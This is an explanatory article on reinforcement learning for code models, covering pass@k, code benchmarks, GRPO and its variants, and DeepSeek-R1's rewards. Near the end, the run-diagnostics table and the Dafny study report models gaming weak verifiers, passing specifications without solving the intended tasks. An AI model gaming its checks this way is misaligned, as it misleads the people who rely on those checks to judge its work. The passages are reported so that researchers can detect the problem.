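# Reinforcement learning for code reasoning in language models: GRPO, verifiable and symbolic rewards, and how far the gains generalise

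## What is trained, how code is checked and how success is counted

In reinforcement learning for code, a language model attempts programming tasks and a program checks each attempt, so no human has to grade the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This happens late in training, when the model can already write plausible code. It has been one of the main ways developers improve coding models since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

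A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol). To produce an answer, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. In reinforcement learning, a model seen as a rule for choosing the next token is called a *policy*.

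### One small task, four kinds of training

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex and HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. One problem asks for a function `incr_list` that adds 1 to every number in a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The function body can be a single line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`.

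*Pretraining* adjusts the model's parameters so that, across an enormous body of text that includes code, the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. It does not train the model on this task explicitly. Given the first line and description of `incr_list`, a pretrained model continues with the sort of code that tends to follow such lines. How well that works depends heavily on how much code was in the text. GPT-3 solved none of the 164 problems. Codex, a GPT model further trained on another 100 billion tokens of Python files from GitHub, solved 28.8% at the first attempt. Its attempts at `incr_list` passed nine times in ten, while its attempts at a harder problem, decoding a scrambled string, passed about once in two hundred.

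*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) keeps the same arithmetic and changes the data. Someone collects descriptions with good answers, here the description of `incr_list` with its one-line body, and training makes those answers more probable. For a description D and a reference answer with tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, it minimises

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, D).

Fine-tuning on correct standalone functions raised Codex's score from 28.8% to 37.7%. But the formula rewards only the given text, so a version of `incr_list` that builds the list in a loop gets no reward, even though it is just as correct. Fine-tuning on a broad mix of requests and good answers produces an *instruction-tuned* model, which does what a user asks instead of just continuing the text.

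*Distillation* is supervised fine-tuning on answers written by a stronger model. The teacher might first reason that each element must increase by one, then give the code, and the student learns to imitate both. This can move a skill into a small model with little compute, provided that a model with the skill already exists.

*Reinforcement learning* drops the reference answer. The policy writes, say, eight complete attempts at `incr_list`; each attempt is a *rollout*. A *verifier*, a program that scores rollouts by a fixed rule, runs every one on some test lists. Perhaps six pass, one changes only the first element and one does not run at all. In the plain version that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out, the reward r is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for anything else, and training looks for the parameters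 θ that maximise the expected reward

J(θ) = E over prompts x [ E over rollouts y of the policy [ r(x, y) ] ].

The update raises the probability of the tokens in the six passing rollouts and lowers that of the tokens in the other two. The loop version now receives full credit. Because the score doesn't depend on a learned model of human preference, researchers call it a *verifiable reward* and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most recent work does the update with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt.

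In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies the correct answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy has to produce them itself, at least occasionally, before there is anything to reinforce. The starting model therefore matters a great deal. Papers call it the *base model*, but the term covers models with quite different training. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. For code, they had to follow the custom of starting from instruction-tuned models, because reinforcement learning on a merely pretrained model tends to be unstable and gains little. One of their coding models, DeepCoder-14B, started from a distilled version of R1, so any gain measured from that starting point is in addition to what the model had already learned from R1.

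### Writing a program

Different papers use "code reasoning" to mean writing a program from a description, predicting what a given program will do, or repairing a fault in a large existing codebase. What a verifier can check depends on the task.

A program written from a description is checked by running it on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the expected ones. It runs inside a sandbox that keeps faulty or malicious code away from the rest of the machine. Comparing the program's text with a reference solution is unreliable because many different programs can do the same job. When Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by textual similarity to the reference, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Passing the tests, however, shows only that a program works on the inputs tested.

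Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how much incorrect code passes HumanEval's tests. The benchmark's problem 58 asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT wrote a function that sorted them but then turned the result into a set, which in Python does not keep its order. The function passed the original tests but failed an added one in which both lists were [6, 8, 1]. The paper's benchmark, **HumanEval+**, keeps the 164 problems and raises the average number of tests for each from under ten to 764, using inputs that ChatGPT proposed and a program then varied. Each problem is still a function header with a description, and a solution counts only if it matches the reference implementation on every test. The stricter tests cut scores by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts allowed,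 and two open models that had scored below ChatGPT now scored above it. By late 2025 the best models were above 95% on the original HumanEval, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), so it no longer separates strong models from one another.

**LiveCodeBench** (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes harder problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem is a page of text with a few sample inputs and outputs, and the model's program must pass hidden tests, about 17 per problem. Every problem carries its contest date, so an evaluator can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. This guards against *contamination*, the presence of benchmark problems or their answers in that data. There is no single LiveCodeBench score, because scores from different date ranges are based on different sets of problems.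 By May 2024 the collection held 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023, while Yue and colleagues used 279 from August 2024 to January 2025.

### Predicting what a program does

In execution prediction, the model is given the finished `incr_list` instead of having to write it, and must state the output for the input [5, 3] without running the code. Checking the answer is easy and almost completely reliable, since the verifier can run the program and compare.

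**CRUXEval** (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) consists of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, all simple enough for a good programmer to trace in about a minute. In one task, the model is given a function and an input and must predict the output. For example, one function strips any letters *a* from the end of a string, then any letters *e* from the end of what remains. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in *e* and so the first step removes nothing. GPT-4 answered "xxxx". In the other task, the model is given an output and must find an input that produces it, and any such input is accepted. In both tasks the verifier runs an assertion that the function of the input equals the output. The choice of functions adds noise of about 1.5 points to each model's score, so a one-point lead means little unless the two models are compared item by item.

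This skill is partly separate from writing code. Gu and colleagues found that base models that scored better on HumanEval also tended to score better on CRUXEval, but distilled models did not follow this pattern. WizardCoder 34B, trained from Code Llama 34B on data distilled from OpenAI's models, rose from 53.7% to 73.2% on HumanEval but did not do significantly better than Code Llama on CRUXEval. The sample of models is small, but it suggests that a gain on one coding benchmark is not necessarily a gain in understanding code.

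A right output can also hide wrong steps. **REval**, the work of Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, puts four questions about the same program and input. Take `incr_list` written as a loop:

```
1  def incr_list(l):
2      out = []
3      for i in l:
4          out.append(i + 1)
5      return out
```

With the input [5, 3], an item in the style of REval would have four questions: whether line 4 runs (yes), what value and type `out` has after line 4 first runs ([6], a list), which line comes next (line 3) and what the function returns ([6, 4]). Accuracy is measured separately for each question. Incremental consistency scores the four answers together. An item scores 1 if all four are right, 1/2 if only the last is wrong, 1/4 if only the last two are wrong, 1/8 if only the first is right, and 0 for any other pattern, such as a correct output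 after a wrong step. The reported figure is the average times 100. CodeLlama-7B-Instruct got 62.6% of the outputs right but only 10.8% of the next lines, which suggests that many of its correct outputs did not come from following the program. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 75.0% accuracy over the four questions but scored only 42.5 for consistency.

These programs are tiny, whereas SWE-FLUX consists of execution questions about whole software projects. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) reports that the top models reached 37.71% on SWE-FLUX.

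### Fixing a reported problem

Issue solving is the task closest to a programmer's daily work. The model gets a bug report or feature request from a real project, together with the project's code, and must produce a patch, which is a list of line changes. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 such cases from 12 Python projects. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the human fixes changed about 33 lines on average. When the benchmark appeared, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the cases.

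**SWE-bench Verified** is the cleaned version of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench cases for vague reports and unfair tests, and 500 made the final set. In one, a user of the algebra library SymPy reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model writes a patch without seeing the tests, which come in two sets. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, and is used to check whether the problem is gone (here, whether `kernS` returns the right expression). The second set passed both before and after the fix, and is used to check whether the patch broke something else. A case counts as resolved only if both sets pass, and the score is the percentage of cases resolved.

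That score depends on both the model and the software around it, which finds files, runs commands and determines when to try again. On a subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on that software. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting them because of faulty tests and contamination.

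### Counting success: pass@k

Models answer with some randomness, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

The naive way to measure it is to draw k attempts per problem and see whether any pass, but the result jumps about from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n of attempts instead, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

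pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. The average over problems is the benchmark score.

Say a model makes n = 10 attempts and c = 2 are correct. For k = 1, the fraction is 8/10 and pass@1 is 0.20. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts and C(8, 5) = 56 ways to pick five wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. (If fewer than k attempts are wrong, every pick contains a success and the estimate is 1.)

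The formula with C(n, k) is unbiased, meaning right on average. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, which gives 0.67, is biased. The 0.2 is itself a noisy estimate, and the noise does not cancel when it passes through the fifth power, so the result is too low on average. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* swaps the labels "biased" and "unbiased" in its table of these formulas.

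Models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k when k is above 1. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at k = 10 the first still scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.999. Much of the argument over what reinforcement learning does to a model is about this difference.

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if the user can tell which attempt is right. The fine-tuned Codex solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts passed the tests. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the attempt with the highest average token probability, the model solved 44.5%. The best sampling temperature, which sets how random the attempts are, also depends on k. For one mid-sized Codex model, it was 0.2 for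 pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

### History: reinforcement learning from execution before 2025

Reinforcement learning from code execution predates R1. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained CodeT5, a 770-million-parameter model, on rewards from running its programs: −1.0 if the program did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1.0 if it passed them all. A second network, the critic, learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and the method used its estimates to spread the single reward over individual tokens. Raw rewards made training unstable, so the method scored each program relative to a baseline program. GRPO's comparison within a group serves the same purpose. On APPS, a set of interview and contest problems, the results were a little over 2% at pass@1 and 20% at pass@1000. PPOCoder and RLTF continued this line of work in 2023.

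*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gave the policy up to three attempts at each contest problem. After each failure, the policy received the error messages and the results of a few public tests. The reward also depended on separate, private tests, so that the policy could not gain by copying expected outputs from the feedback. The reward was +1 for passing all tests and −1 for failing, with a penalty of 0.2 for a response without valid code. Training raised the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B's solve rate on the test problems of the CodeContests benchmark from 27.5% to 40.1%.

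Much of the gain came from better use of feedback. Before training, the 8B version did slightly worse with three successive attempts guided by error messages (10.5%) than with three independent ones (11.8%). Training raised the first figure to 16.0% and lowered the second to 9.7%. When the researchers gave the trained models error messages from an unrelated problem, their repairs got much worse, so the models were responding to the messages. With a budget of 100 responses and ten submissions, the 70B model improved only from 50.3% to 54.5%, which Gehring and colleagues took as further evidence that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied.

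They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the common choice for language models. PPO evaluates each response against a forecast of the reward to expect at that point. The forecast comes from a second learned function, which GRPO does not use.

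## The GRPO update, step by step

A reward means little until one knows what to expect. A pass on a problem the policy nearly always solves is routine, while a pass on one it nearly always fails carries a lot of information, so PPO scales each update by the *advantage*, the amount by which the outcome beat the forecast. For a prompt x and a rollout y of |y| tokens, PPO maximises

J(θ) = E [ (1/|y|) Σₜ min( ρₜ Aₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aₜ ) ].

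Here Aₜ is the advantage at token t, and ρₜ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The learned function that makes the forecast is called the *value model*. It is usually a network about as large as the policy, and it takes up memory and compute. Its task is also awkward, because a test suite gives one result for a finished program, but the value model has to predict that result at every token, including halfway through a line.

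*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced the value model's estimate with the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt. The paper applied GRPO to mathematics and scored the rollouts with a learned reward model. Replacing the reward model with a verifier leaves the update unchanged.

### The objective

For each prompt, GRPO samples G rollouts y₁ … y_G from the old policy π_old and maximises

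J(θ) = E [ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Âᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Âᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ],

where, for token t of rollout i,

- Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
- ρᵢₜ = π_θ(token) / π_old(token)
- Dᵢₜ = π_ref(token) / π_θ(token) − log( π_ref(token) / π_θ(token) ) − 1

and every probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before.

The advantage Âᵢ is the same for every token of a rollout. If one bad line makes a ten-line program fail, the update also lowers the probability of the nine good lines. Token-level rewards are meant to avoid this. Over many rollouts, much of this effect cancels out because the good lines also appear in programs that pass.

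The probability ratio ρᵢₜ measures how far the policy has moved since it generated the rollout. It equals 1 at the first update on a fresh batch and drifts when the trainer splits a large batch into several updates. The clip limits that drift. With ε = 0.2, this term stops raising the probability of a token in a successful rollout once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a failed rollout once it has dropped by 20%. Taking the minimum leaves the other two cases unclipped, so the objective can still correct a token's probability if it has moved the wrong way. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and the clip had no effect.

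The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model at the start of training. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when the two models assign a token the same probability and positive otherwise. For example, if the policy has halved a token's probability, D = 2 − log 2 − 1, about 0.31. PPO usually subtracts such a penalty from the reward, but GRPO keeps it outside the reward so that it doesn't affect the advantages. With the original settings of 64 rollouts per question and β = 0.04, training raised an instruction-tuned 7B model from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark.

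### One update, with numbers

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for one task, and two of them pass. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

At the first update every ratio is 1 and the policy still equals the reference, so only the advantages matter. Each token's log-probability gets a push of Âᵢ/(G|yᵢ|). If all eight programs are 50 tokens long, that is +0.0043 per token in the passes and −0.0014 per token in the failures. An opening token that all eight programs share gets two pushes of +0.0043 and six of −0.0014, which cancel. The update therefore acts only where the passing programs differ from the failing ones.

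The same arithmetic for other groups of eight:

| Passes | Mean | Standard deviation | Each pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

(These use the population standard deviation. Code that divides by G − 1 instead gets +1.62 and −0.54 for two passes.)

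A lone pass gets the biggest individual advantage but doesn't produce the biggest update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for pass/fail rewards, the group's update is the average gradient of the passes minus that of the failures, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. The proof leaves out clipping, the KL term and differences in length. The multiplier is 0.5 for an evenly split group and 0.33 for a group with one pass in eight.

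Using rewards of 2 and 0 instead of 1 and 0 doesn't change the advantages. With two passes, the mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, and (2 − 0.5)/0.866 is again 1.73. Normalisation cancels any rescaling or shift of the rewards, so +1 and −1 also give the same advantages. Stronger updates therefore require a higher learning rate.

### When a group teaches nothing

If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the formula gives 0/0. Implementations avoid this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward on these eight rollouts.

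For a problem that the policy solves with probability p, this happens with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

At a 1% success rate and 16 rollouts, the second term is 0.99¹⁶ = 0.85, so every rollout fails in about 85% of groups. With 64 rollouts, the figure is still 53%. Easy problems also produce many groups with identical rewards. At a 90% success rate, every rollout passes in 43% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards.

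Partial credit for passing some of the tests can break such ties, but the standardisation can give small rewards too much weight. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when all answers in a group are equally right or wrong, side rewards for length or format determine the advantage. Because the advantage is scale-invariant, if eight programs all fail and the shortest gets a bonus of 0.01 for brevity, its advantage is +2.65, the same as a single correct program would get among seven wrong ones.

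More rollouts per problem help, but the number needed depends on the problem's difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculate that 11 rollouts recover 95% of the average update that a very large group would give on a problem with a 50% success rate, while a problem with a 5% success rate needs 69. With a fixed budget, though, using more rollouts per problem means training on fewer problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per problem at a constant total and found almost no difference. Choosing problems of suitable difficulty looks more effective than adding rollouts.

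### Two biases in the formula

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced two biases to the two divisions in GRPO's objective.

Dividing by |yᵢ| spreads a rollout's advantage over its tokens. If a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token (before the division by G) is 0.0058 for 100 tokens and 0.00058 for 1,000, so each token in a longer wrong answer receives a smaller penalty. Correct answers receive a larger reward per token when they are short. The division may be part of the reason that answers grew steadily longer as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of R1 without supervised fine-tuning. Many people took the growth as a sign of deeper reasoning.

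Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5B pretrained model on mathematics problems with GRPO and with their corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. They also found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, so switching algorithms does not guarantee avoiding it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) independently reports that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than from right answers alone.

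The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives very easy and very hard problems more weight than they would otherwise have, though still less than problems with even odds. In a group with one pass in eight, the advantages average 0.66 in size, against 1 for four in eight, so the group gets two thirds of the update of an evenly split group. Without the division, it would get 44%. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the bias as larger advantages for very easy and very hard problems than for problems with even odds, but that holds only for the one rare pass or failure in a group.

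Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation and replaces |yᵢ| with a constant, such as the maximum length. The advantage is then the reward minus the group mean. Up to a constant factor, this equals the older RLOO estimator, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. Without the standard deviation, the update depends on the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 2 and 0 produce twice the update that rewards of 1 and 0 do.

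The extra weight on hard problems may not be a fault. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled, but the simulation involved no language model and represented each problem as a single adjustable success probability. In real training, Khatri and colleagues got similar results whether they divided by the group's standard deviation, divided by the whole batch's, or did not divide at all. It makes more sense to fix the length bias first.

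### DAPO and the loss of variety

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, published *DAPO* in the same month as Dr. GRPO. Many later projects copied its fixes to GRPO. The team had tried to reproduce DeepSeek's results on Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Trained with plain GRPO, the model scored 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same model.

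One cause was a collapse in *entropy*, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Within some groups the rollouts had become nearly identical, and identical rollouts get identical rewards. Yu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to the clip. With ε = 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its push stops, while a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, so the clip never restrains it. The clip therefore holds back the unlikely tokens that might open a new approach. Their fix, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The difference compounds, so if the limit binds every time, ten batches take a 1% token to 12% instead of 6%.

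With *dynamic sampling*, the trainer discards groups that all pass or all fail, since their advantages are zero, and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full. This requires more rollouts, but the run reached the same accuracy in less time because it needed fewer updates.

*Token-level averaging* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a long rollout counts as much as one in a short rollout. The aim is much the same as Dr. GRPO's, which is to stop long samples full of gibberish and repetition from getting too small a penalty.

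Rollouts cut off at the length limit need separate handling, because the verifier marks them as failures even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. The team first left them out of the update, then added a penalty that grows over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

Adding the changes one after another gave these scores:

| Setting | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out truncated rollouts | 36 |
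| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level averaging | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The total gain is convincing, and it took half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run. The gains credited to individual changes are less convincing, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and each change's contribution depends on what the team had already added.

Loss of variety also occurs in code. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 25,000 and on 81,000 real programming problems. In both cases the gains levelled off early as entropy fell, and tripling the number of problems did not improve results proportionally. Training on the smaller set plus 20,000 synthetic problems gave better results than the larger set on most of the coding measures, which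 suggests that task variety was the limiting factor.

### One ratio for the whole rollout

GRPO gives a single reward to a whole rollout but computes a separate probability ratio for every token. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team argue that this is a mistake. Such a ratio corrects for the difference between two distributions only on average over many samples, and each position has just one sampled token, so the ratio mostly adds noise. The noise builds up over long answers and can make the training run collapse permanently.

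Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per rollout, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

sᵢ = ( π_θ(yᵢ) / π_old(yᵢ) )^(1/|yᵢ|).

GSPO then clips entire rollouts, and its limits have to be far tighter than GRPO's. If one token's probability doubles in a successful 1,000-token rollout and the rest stay the same, GRPO drops that token from the update and keeps the other 999. In GSPO the ratio is 2^(1/1000), or about 1.0007, which is over the upper limit of 1.0004 that Zheng and colleagues used, so the whole rollout is dropped. In their experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster.

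GSPO was developed mainly for *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, or experts. In a 48-layer Qwen model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same rollout were different after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO trained this model properly only when the team stored the old choice of experts and forced the new policy to reuse it, a workaround that GSPO did not need.

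Later evidence supports GSPO more than the explanation for why it works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares two training runs of a mixture-of-experts Qwen model of the same size, both with GSPO's clipping but only one with the sequence ratio as a weight. The learning curves mostly overlap, so the benefit probably comes from the clipping. GSPO can still be unstable. Several of Khatri and colleagues' GSPO runs diverged midway, and on Llama-4 Scout, a large mixture-of-experts model, going back to an earlier checkpoint didn't help. The original clipping limits also worked poorly, and they had to be raised by a factor of ten or more. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that a shared ratio also makes it less clear which tokens deserve the credit.

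### Rollouts that lag behind the policy

Generating rollouts takes much longer than updating on them, so in large projects some GPUs generate continuously while others train. By the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the policy has changed. The ratio can therefore differ from 1, and the clip can take effect, even at the first update on a batch.

Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of arranging this. In the older one, the generators finish a large batch and the trainer makes up to eight updates on it, the last of them on stale data. In the other, PipelineRL, the generators receive new parameters as soon as they exist, even in the middle of a rollout, so several successive versions of the policy may write parts of the same program. PipelineRL kept the data fresher and the hardware busier, and it reached about the same final accuracy with clearly less compute. Letting the trainer run at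 most four or at most eight updates ahead worked equally well.

Besides staleness, software differences can also distort the ratio. Generators and trainers usually run different software, which computes slightly different probabilities for the same token from the same parameters, so the ratio is wrong before any training has happened. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision in both the generator and the trainer raised the accuracy that one study's early setup was approaching from 52% to 61%, a gain that few changes to the formula itself come close to matching.

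### What survives at scale, and what projects use in 2026

Most of these repairs come with a comparison by the people who proposed them, on one model and one budget. The work of Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta, is the main controlled comparison, with over 400,000 GPU-hours of training. They fitted each run's pass rate R on held-out problems to a curve in compute C,

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ),

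where R₀ is the starting pass rate, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B the steepness. This separates two things that a single score mixes up, how good a method eventually gets and how quickly it gets there. A method that leads at a small budget can have the lower ceiling.

The margin of error on A, estimated from three repeated runs, was about 0.02. When components were changed one at a time in an early setup, the loss function and numerical precision affected the ceiling most. GSPO and CISPO both clearly beat DAPO's loss. CISPO, from MiniMax, caps the ratio and uses it as a plain weight, so no token drops out of the update. With DAPO's loss, the ceiling also depended on the upper clip.

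The team then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL and removed them one at a time. Almost every version reached the same ceiling, within the margin of error, and differed only in speed. Even the version with DAPO's loss reached it. The fixes therefore overlap, and a project already using several should expect little from adding another. Yue and colleagues likewise found only small differences among six algorithms. ScaleRL's ceiling rose more with other changes, from 0.61 to 0.645 with either longer answers or larger batches, and to 0.71 with the larger Scout model.

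The curve was fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000-hour run on mathematics problems, and it predicted the rest closely. A joint run on mathematics and code also gave smooth curves, but *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and noticeably more erratic on code. It also notes that the curve levels off so late that most projects never reach that point, and that a straight line in the logarithm of compute fits just as well over the range of compute those projects cover.

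Recent projects agree on dropping the KL penalty. Sancaktar and colleagues left it out for code, as did *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) for mathematics with tools. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty protects a learned reward model, which becomes unreliable when the policy's outputs differ too much from the data the reward model was trained on. A verifier doesn't need this protection because it applies the same rule to every output. Dropping the reference model also saves memory.

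Practice varies on everything else. Sancaktar and colleagues also dropped the division by the standard deviation, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* kept it, along with the per-rollout averaging that causes the length bias. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to understand short video dramas, used DAPO's higher clip and token-level averaging but not its dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on DAPO and keeps dynamic sampling. For agents that take many steps, *ACLArena* (2026) and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) chose GSPO for its stability. Readers therefore learn fairly little from the description "trained with GRPO" unless they also know which of these parts the model's makers kept.

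### What to watch during a run

| Sign | Likely fault | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Most groups all fail or all pass | Problems too hard or too easy for the policy | Change the problems; use dynamic sampling |
| Wrong answers lengthen while accuracy stands still | Length bias | Divide by a constant or by the group's total tokens |
| Over 10% of rollouts hit the length limit | Instability on its way | Raise the limit or force an early finish |
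| Entropy drops fast and rollouts look alike | Lost variety | Raise the upper clip; add more varied problems |
| Entropy climbs and answers turn to gibberish | Long bad rollouts escaping their penalty | Token-level averaging |
| Generator and trainer disagree on probabilities | Numerical mismatch or stale rollouts | 32-bit final layer; shorter lag |
| Training reward rises, held-out accuracy doesn't | Overfitting | Fresh problems; an earlier checkpoint |
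| Reward rises surprisingly fast | A verifier that the policy can fool | Read the rollouts that pass |

The share of rollouts cut off by the length limit is the clearest warning of a breakdown. Khatri and colleagues found that, at their usual batch size, runs typically broke down once this share reached 10 to 15%, and did not recover without intervention. Plain GRPO broke down this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. In stable runs of the same size, the share stayed below 5% nearly all the time.

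A change in response length doesn't by itself show whether training is going well. Yu and colleagues interpret length only together with held-out accuracy, because it can stall or shrink for long stretches of a healthy run. In code reasoning, shorter responses may be the goal. *CodeReasoner* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO on models that predict what a program does, to shorten the long, repetitive reasoning they had learned from distillation.

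Entropy is a less reliable guide than its popularity suggests. Yu and colleagues recommend keeping it rising slowly, but it fell in every experiment that Khatri and colleagues ran. Two of their runs, which used different batch sizes, had nearly identical entropy throughout, yet one did much better on outside benchmarks. A gradual decline may therefore not matter, though a sudden collapse deserves attention.

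A rising reward can be misleading, and it is hard to question because it is what everyone hopes to see. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used GRPO to train models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification. The share of programs that passed verification rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but many of the specifications were too weak, and the models had learned to satisfy them without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the models retry with the verifier's feedback, the pass rate went from 9.7% to 31.1%.

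## Rewarding code that passes its tests

Most projects verify code with a test suite, which is simpler than Tan's proof checker. The reward is only as good as the tests, and good tests are surprisingly hard to get.

### DeepSeek-R1

Most later studies copy R1 or compare their results with it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes its training, and a longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the settings and the data. The team first trained R1-Zero, the version without supervised fine-tuning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active per token. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, and the run lasted 10,400 updates and cost about $202,000 in GPU rental.

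The model was prompted to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. For the accuracy reward, the verifier compared final answers in mathematics with the known result and ran final answers in programming against predefined tests. The format reward depended on the tags. Neither reward scored the reasoning itself.

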